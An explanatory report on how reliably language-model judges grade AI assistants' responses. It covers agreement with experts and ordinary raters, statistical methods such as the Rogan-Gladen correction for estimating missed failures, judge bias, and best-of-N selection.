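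This leniency could have affected the choice between two versions of a model. The university's assistant used a compressed version of a small model, which is cheaper to run. When Farinas and colleagues tried the uncompressed version through another provider, the average correctness score from human raters rose by 0.19. The judge's average rose by only about 0.04, so a developer who relied on the judge would have missed most of the improvement.

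Agreement on correctness was also higher for the better version, with a *κ* of 0.463 and 30 of 43 scores matching. A lenient judge would produce this pattern, because better answers contain fewer faults for it to overlook. But two versions of one assistant are too few to establish a general relationship, and the versions differed in more than compression.

Judges can also be too strict. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 413 business tasks that 47 experts wrote from their own experience in Europe. Two experts graded each response from six models, which took more than 4,000 hours. They used a rubric to score general qualities such as reasoning from 1 to 5, and marked whether the response met each of 5 to 10 requirements on a checklist by the task's author. DeepSeek v4-Pro then graded the responses the same way.

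| Model | Average rubric score (experts / judge) | Checklist requirements met (experts / judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 / 4.54 | 61.9% / 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 / 4.11 | 58.4% / 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 / 3.86 | 51.5% / 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 / 3.45 | 47.5% / 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 / 3.22 | 42.9% / 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 / 2.72 | 37.8% / 27.2% |

On the rubric, the judge overrated the three best models and underrated the other three. On the checklist, it was stricter than the experts with all six. It still ranked the models in the same order as the experts did, so it would have been more reliable for choosing the best model than for measuring how good each one was. These results are averages, so they don't show how many individual failures the judge missed.

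The way Arnal and colleagues selected the tasks may explain some of the strictness. Task authors had to revise a task or its checklist until an automatic grader scored another model's answer as meeting no more than 60% of the requirements. This took about 30 attempts on average. The process may have favored checklists that language models mark strictly, although the grader at that stage was a Gemini model, not DeepSeek.

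### Where judges and people agree closely

Some judges match experts much better than these. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of language-model judges in medicine and compared results from those that reported one of three common measures.

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 13 | 66–96% | 83% |
| Cohen's *κ* | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
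| Correlation with experts' scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

The highest agreement came from a group of four models that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. In another study, a judge agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 separate statements from summaries of hospital stays. Agreement was 73% for mental-health counseling, where the criteria were more subjective. As with Judge A, high agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge catches many failures. However, one judge reached a *κ* of 0.88 on the quality of medical images, which is hard to achieve by passing nearly everything.

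One possible explanation for the best results is that the right answer was known, which makes judging easier. For example, in *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 graded answers to factual questions, such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. It only had to check whether the answer matched an accepted one.

The researchers also removed essential details from some questions, so that the right response was to ask what the user meant, which models almost never did. Answering anyway is a pragmatic failure, but the researchers had already established that each question was ambiguous, so the judge only had to check whether the model had asked for clarification.

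A known answer isn't enough to make a judge reliable, though, because the judge of the Polish rulings had one too. *No Free Labels* found that references greatly improved judges' accuracy on its finance questions, but it counted a response with any mistake as incorrect. A legal ruling can reach the right outcome for bad reasons, as Claude's largely did, so a judge has to decide how serious each departure from the model answer is.

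A second explanation is that judges do better with narrow criteria. This fits the results on hospital summaries, which the researchers had broken into single statements. It also fits the results on the student assistant, where the judge matched people better on groundedness than on correctness. Narrow criteria help people too. In *EuroExec*, two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.52 on the checklist but only 0.29 on the rubric.

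But some narrow questions are hard for judges. The lowest agreement in the healthcare review, 66%, was for deciding whether a link between biomedical terms was correct, too broad, too narrow or wrong. Agreement is harder with four labels than with two, but telling these four apart also requires specialist knowledge. In another study in the review, Claude Opus 4.6 had the narrow task of checking medical concepts, and its agreement with people fell from a *κ* of 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts.

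How much expertise it takes to see an error therefore seems to matter most. Known answers and narrow criteria help because an expert has already done the difficult part, and the judge only has to make a comparison. They help less when the judge must still decide what an error means for a patient or a court. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different judges and tasks, and none varied the three factors separately.

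### When the experts disagree

Experts' grades are an uncertain standard when the experts disagree with one another. Arnal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's *τ*, which compares two rankings of the same responses:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here *C* is the number of pairs of responses that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. When two experts ranked the six responses to a task by preference, their average *τ* was 0.34, so they agreed on about 67% of the pairs. The judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other, with an average *τ* of 0.47, or about 74% of the pairs.

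Arnal and colleagues consider this an artifact of the judge's more widely spread scores. The spread is unlikely to be the main reason, because *τ* depends only on the order of the responses, which stretching the scores doesn't change. A simpler explanation is that each expert's ranking combines a shared standard with personal preferences and mistakes, and that the judge's ranking contains less of these personal differences.

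This means that a judge can agree with experts better than they agree with each other and still be well short of the shared standard. Suppose each expert's score is the sum of a shared part and an independent personal part of the same typical size for every expert. If the correlation between two experts is *r*, a judge that measured the shared part perfectly would have a correlation with each expert of

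$$\sqrt{r}$$

For the rubric scores in *EuroExec*, the correlation between experts (*r*) is 0.29, so a judge that captured everything the experts have in common would reach a correlation of about 0.54 with a single expert. A judge with a correlation of 0.40 would agree with an expert more closely than another expert typically does, but would still miss much of what the experts have in common.

Reported agreement also depends on how researchers combine the experts' labels. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time. The first figure overstates agreement because when the experts split between two labels, the judge is counted as right whichever of the two it picks.

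A majority vote can be wrong too, especially about subtle failures. If only one of three lawyers notices that a ruling relies on the wrong paragraph, the majority label will be "acceptable." The comparison will then count a language-model judge's correct objection as a false alarm and count a judge that misses the error as correct. Researchers could reduce this problem by having experts discuss their reasons before settling on a label, as the safety researchers did for TASTE, though discussion may lead people to defer to a confident colleague.

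### What ordinary raters miss

Many studies compare judges with ordinary raters to avoid the cost of experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested how much this changes the result. They collected 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 was asked to choose the better answer, as were ten dietitians for the diet questions and ten clinical psychologists for the mental health questions. In a follow-up, ten ordinary users for each subject did the same.

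| Who agreed with whom | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with ordinary users | 80% | 80% |

The experts' comments suggest why the judge was closer to ordinary users. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked dangers like this and tended to prefer detailed answers, while the experts sometimes worried that too much detail would confuse or alarm a patient. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the judge may be closer to ordinary users because developers train models mainly on ordinary people's preferences, but they did not test this explanation.

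The judge's percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each is a count out of 25 questions. If so, the judge agreed with ordinary users on only four or five more questions per subject than with experts, and telling it to act as an expert raised agreement by only one question. The researchers report a highly significant difference between users and experts, but 25 questions per subject is a small sample, and GPT-4 is now old. The study is evidence that the choice of raters can matter, but weaker evidence of how much it matters for current judges.

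A judge can look perfect when it is compared with ordinary raters who miss the same failures. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are defective, but only a specialist would notice 6 of the defects. If the judge and the ordinary raters each flag only the 4 obvious ones, the judge's agreement and recall are both 100% when measured against the raters' labels. Against a specialist's labels, its agreement is still 94%, but its recall is 40%. Adding more ordinary raters wouldn't reveal the difference, because they would miss the same 6 defects.

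In everyday dialogue, the user is often the one with the knowledge needed to judge a response. For example, when a customer mentions a dairy allergy but says "confirm anyway" to a flat white, only the customer knows whether the coffee is for a friend. A panel of nutritionists could say that the coffee contains milk, but they would have to guess what the customer wanted.

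## Estimating how many failures a judge has missed

A developer checking a deployed judge will usually start with the conversations it flagged, since there are few of them and somebody has to read them anyway. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 conversations, and people confirm that 160 of the 200 are defective. The judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is then 80%. But its recall, the share of all failures that it flags, also depends on how many failures are in the other 9,800 conversations, which the developer can't tell from the flagged ones. The judge caught 160 of 180 failures, or 89%, if the others contain 20, but only 160 of 2,160, or 7%, if they contain 2,000.

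### Reading what the judge passed

To estimate recall, people have to read a random sample of the conversations the judge passed. Suppose they read 300 and find that 15, or 5%, are defective. If the same share of all 9,800 passed conversations is defective, the judge missed about 490 failures.

| | Defective | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (all checked) | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Passed (estimated from 300) | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
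| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The judge's recall is therefore about 160/650, or 25%. It still agrees with people on 94.7% of conversations, while a judge that flagged nothing would agree on 93.5%.

Finding 15 defects in 300 is compatible with a true rate of about 3.1% to 8.1% (a 95% Wilson interval, which suits small counts). At those rates, the judge missed roughly 300 to 790 failures, and its recall is 17% to 35%. The range is wide, but it rules out a recall of 80%.

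The judge could have missed failures even if people found no defects in the 300. If 1% of the passed conversations were defective, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. By the statistical rule of three, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* checks with no defects. Here, the judge could have missed as many as 98 failures, which would make its recall as low as 62%. To show that recall was at least 90%, people would have to check about 1,650 passed conversations without finding a defect.

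Published checks can be much smaller. For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), an author labeled 29 of 300 turns that the study's detector had passed. Even if none of those 29 turns had a defect, the defect rate among passed turns could still be about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the people reading the sample notice every defect. Two people labeled a sample of the ordering agent's conversations for *Catching One in Five*. They disagreed about eight conversations, and in seven of these one person had overlooked a real defect. If the reviewers in the audit noticed only two-thirds of the defects in their sample, the judge would have missed about 735 failures, and its recall would be 18%.

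### Correcting a reported failure rate

A developer who knows a judge's recall and specificity can use them to correct the failure rate it measures on later conversations. The method comes from medicine. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Let *d* be the true share of defective responses, *f* the share that the judge flags, *q* its recall and *p* its specificity. The flags consist of caught failures and false alarms:

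$$f = dq + (1-d)(1-p)$$

Solving for *d* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{f + p - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

The denominator is Youden's *J*. For the judge in the audit, *q* is 0.246 and *p* is 0.996. If that judge flags 3% of conversations the next month instead of 2%, the estimated failure rate rises from 6.5% to 10.6%.

*Catching One in Five* illustrates the formula with a judge that flags 10% of responses and has a recall of about 0.2.

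| Specificity | Recall 0.18 | Recall 0.20 | Recall 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 56% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 53% | 47% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 33% | 29% |

With a recall of 0.20, the estimated failure rate is 0.10/0.20 = 50% if specificity is perfect and 0.05/0.15 = 33% if specificity is 0.95. At a specificity of 0.90, the estimate would be zero because false alarms alone would account for every flag. These figures are illustrative, since the researchers never measured specificity and their recall figure counts recurring problems instead of individual conversations.

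The formula can't estimate the failure rate from a judge that flags nothing. When the ordering agent's gate passed every conversation in a batch, *f* was 0 and the numerator was *p* − 1, which makes the estimate zero or negative whenever *J* is positive. If the gate can't flag quality problems at all, then *q* = 0 and *p* = 1, and the formula becomes 0/0. Such a gate would pass every conversation whatever the failure rate, so only human labels can show what the rate was.

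### How uncertain the corrected rate is

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected rate. The paper treats "correct" as the positive class, so its specificity is this report's recall, and its sensitivity is this report's specificity.

They first show which way an uncorrected judge errs. Its pass rate is too high whenever the true pass rate is below

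$$\frac{1-q}{(1-q)+(1-p)}$$

and too low above it. With a recall of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, the crossover is at 75%. For the judge in the audit it is 99.4%, so this judge would overrate almost any assistant.

The variance of the corrected failure rate has three sources:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{d}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + \dfrac{d^2 q(1-q)}{m_d} + \dfrac{(1-d)^2 p(1-p)}{m_a}}{(p+q-1)^2}$$

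Here *n* is the number of responses that only the judge has graded, and *m_d* and *m_a* are the numbers of defective and acceptable responses that people have labeled. Having the judge grade more responses shrinks only the first term. A small *J* makes all three terms larger.

Suppose recall is 0.7, specificity is 0.9, the true failure rate is 10%, and the judge has graded so many responses that the first term is negligible. With human labels for 100 defective and 100 acceptable responses, the 95% margin is about 9 percentage points either way. Nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most responses are acceptable. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten responses of each kind first and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels. In this example, their rule would give 50 defective and 150 acceptable responses, which cuts the margin to about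 7.5 points.

Yet if people labeled 200 random responses without using the judge, the margin of error would be about 4 points. Lee and colleagues show that, when recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the corrected judge to do better than that. If both are 90%, the judge helps only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. For an assistant with a pass rate of 93.5%, like the one in the audit, both would need to be about 95%. Prediction-powered inference avoids most of this problem because it can give a poor judge little weight.

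Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena. None beat human labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did beat human labels alone on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The intervals contained the true rate in about 95% of 10,000 simulated repetitions, whereas intervals based on the judge's raw pass rate almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, the former contained each of six models' true win rates in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

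### When the error rates change

The Rogan-Gladen formula still works if failures are more or less common in new conversations than in the labeled ones, as long as the judge's recall and specificity stay the same.

The judge with a recall of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 passes 60% of a labeled set in which half the responses are defective, which is 10 points too many. On live traffic in which 10% are defective, it passes 84%. Subtracting the 10 points, as the basic form of prediction-powered inference does, gives an estimated pass rate of 74%, but the true rate is 90%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate gives the correct failure rate, (0.16 − 0.10)/0.60 = 10%.

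However, recall and specificity often don't stay the same. Fiedler measured the error rates of Mistral Large as a judge of Qwen 2.5's biology answers, then applied the same rates to its verdicts on Gemma 3's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts showed it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction widened the estimated deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

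Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A refined form of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. No correction can make the results of such a poor judge reliable.

When there are few human labels, another option is to limit how far the judge's estimated error rates can differ from those measured on the labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) choose the failure rate, recall and false-alarm rate that together best explain both the human labels and the judge's verdicts, but they restrict recall and the false-alarm rate to 75% intervals based on the human labels. For example, if a judge caught 5 of 20 labeled failures, the recall estimate would have to lie between roughly 17%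 and 38%.

These limits reduce random error but introduce some bias when they exclude the true value. On simulated and real data, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all responses alike. A version that grouped responses by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. But the limits come from the same labels as the rest of the estimate, so they can't reveal a kind of failure that the labeled set lacks.

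### Why verdicts alone are not enough

A judge's flag rate depends on how many responses are defective, what share of those it catches, and what share of good responses it wrongly flags. Without human labels, all three are unknown. Even if the judge never flags a good response, a flag rate of 10% could mean that 10% of responses are defective and it catches them all, or that 50% are defective and it catches a fifth.

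Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result for pairwise comparisons. Judges often prefer elaborate answers, and a common fix is to estimate this preference statistically and subtract it. The model behind the fix is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(u_a - u_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)\big)$$

where *u* is an answer's quality, *x* is how elaborate it is, *c* is the strength of the judge's preference for elaboration, and *σ* converts the result to a probability. Suppose an elaborate answer (*x* = 1) keeps beating a plain one (*x* = 0). It may be better by 2 units with an unbiased judge, or equally good with a bias of *c* = 2. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts.

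In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the researchers found that every split between quality and bias fit the data equally well. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. The usual fix gives an answer only because it assumes in advance that quality is unrelated to elaboration. It therefore helps where that is roughly true and does harm where better answers really are more detailed. (A preference for the first or second position is easier to measure, because evaluators can swap the order.)

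Xu and colleagues suggest collecting a few trusted human labels and applying the correction only if it improves agreement with them. Alternatively, they suggest writing the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the judge's preference for one style. Bias varied by model, and the correction helped considerably with five cheaper judges but did nothing for the leading ones.

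### Why recall on planted errors may not transfer

Researchers sometimes report high recall on errors they planted. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a majority of judges caught 87% of the faults injected into clinical agents' runs. Such a figure may be a poor substitute for auditing live conversations when a developer applies the Rogan-Gladen formula.

The corrected failure rate can be badly wrong because overall recall is an average across kinds of failure, and the planted errors may contain a different mix from real failures. Suppose a judge catches 90% of obvious errors and 10% of pragmatic failures. If 80% of the planted errors are obvious, its measured recall is 74%, but if only 30% of real failures are obvious, its recall on real conversations is 34%. With a true failure rate of 10% and no false alarms, it would flag 3.4% of conversations. Dividing that by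 the measured recall of 74% gives a corrected rate of 4.6%, less than half the true rate.

Measured catch rates can differ nearly this much between kinds of error. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), judges checked training examples with injected errors. For examples from the two larger generator models, they caught 82% to 90% of contradictions of a source and subject-area mismatches, but only 28% to 42% of flawed instructions. Detecting those flaws required reasoning about what an instruction was meant to achieve. Catch rates can also differ by subject. In Fiedler's tests, Gemma 4 31B caught 89% of Gemma 3's wrong answers in engineering but 44% in biology.

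Missing information is particularly hard for judges to notice. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of accurate medical consultation notes by removing, adding or altering a fact. They compared the ratings that eight versions of a judge gave each flawed copy and its original. Where guessing would score 50%, the judges scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% on removed ones. The version that did best on removed facts flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the accurate ones.

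A reply that ignores a user's allergy poses a similar problem, since it may contain no wrong words for the judge to notice. Fox and colleagues improved detection with a prompt that had the judge list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note. With more room to reason, the judge caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the accurate ones. But it flagged every note that scored below 10 out of 10. Among notes from commercial products, 44% of those in which a panel had found no fault scored below 10, so specificity may not transfer either.

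Planted labels can mislead in other ways:

- They can make a judge seem too strict. When researchers reviewed 25 apparent false alarms for *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), 22 turned out to be real errors other than the planted one.
- They can credit a judge with detecting what it can't see, as Mohammadi's comparison with faultless twins showed for refund faults that left the reply unchanged.

On their conference poster, Lee and colleagues suggest dividing responses into groups on which the judge's error rates differ, correcting the estimate for each group, and averaging the results. A developer could do this for single-turn and cross-turn failures with enough labels for each, but the 15 defects in the audit are too few to split.

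### Choosing the best of several responses

Developers also generate several replies to the same request and send the one a judge scores highest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that a judge can look good on an overall measure and still choose replies badly.

Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable. But choosing the response it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

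In an example from the paper, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the 0.90 response, while a random choice averages about 0.74. A judge that captures 21% of the difference would average only about 0.78.

The overall correlation was misleading because it mostly reflected differences between prompts. Some requests tend to get poor responses from every model, and a judge that gives all those responses low scores will correlate with the reference scores even if it can't identify the best response to each request. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. For example, a judge might give low scores to every reply about late dinners near airports without scoring the one that warns the user nothing will be open above the others.

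GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time, which made it harder to choose between them. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a set of 7,000 pairs, and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21% to 61%. That set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response, and direct comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four responses. The reference scores came from an earlier evaluation pipeline, so they may not match what users would have chosen.
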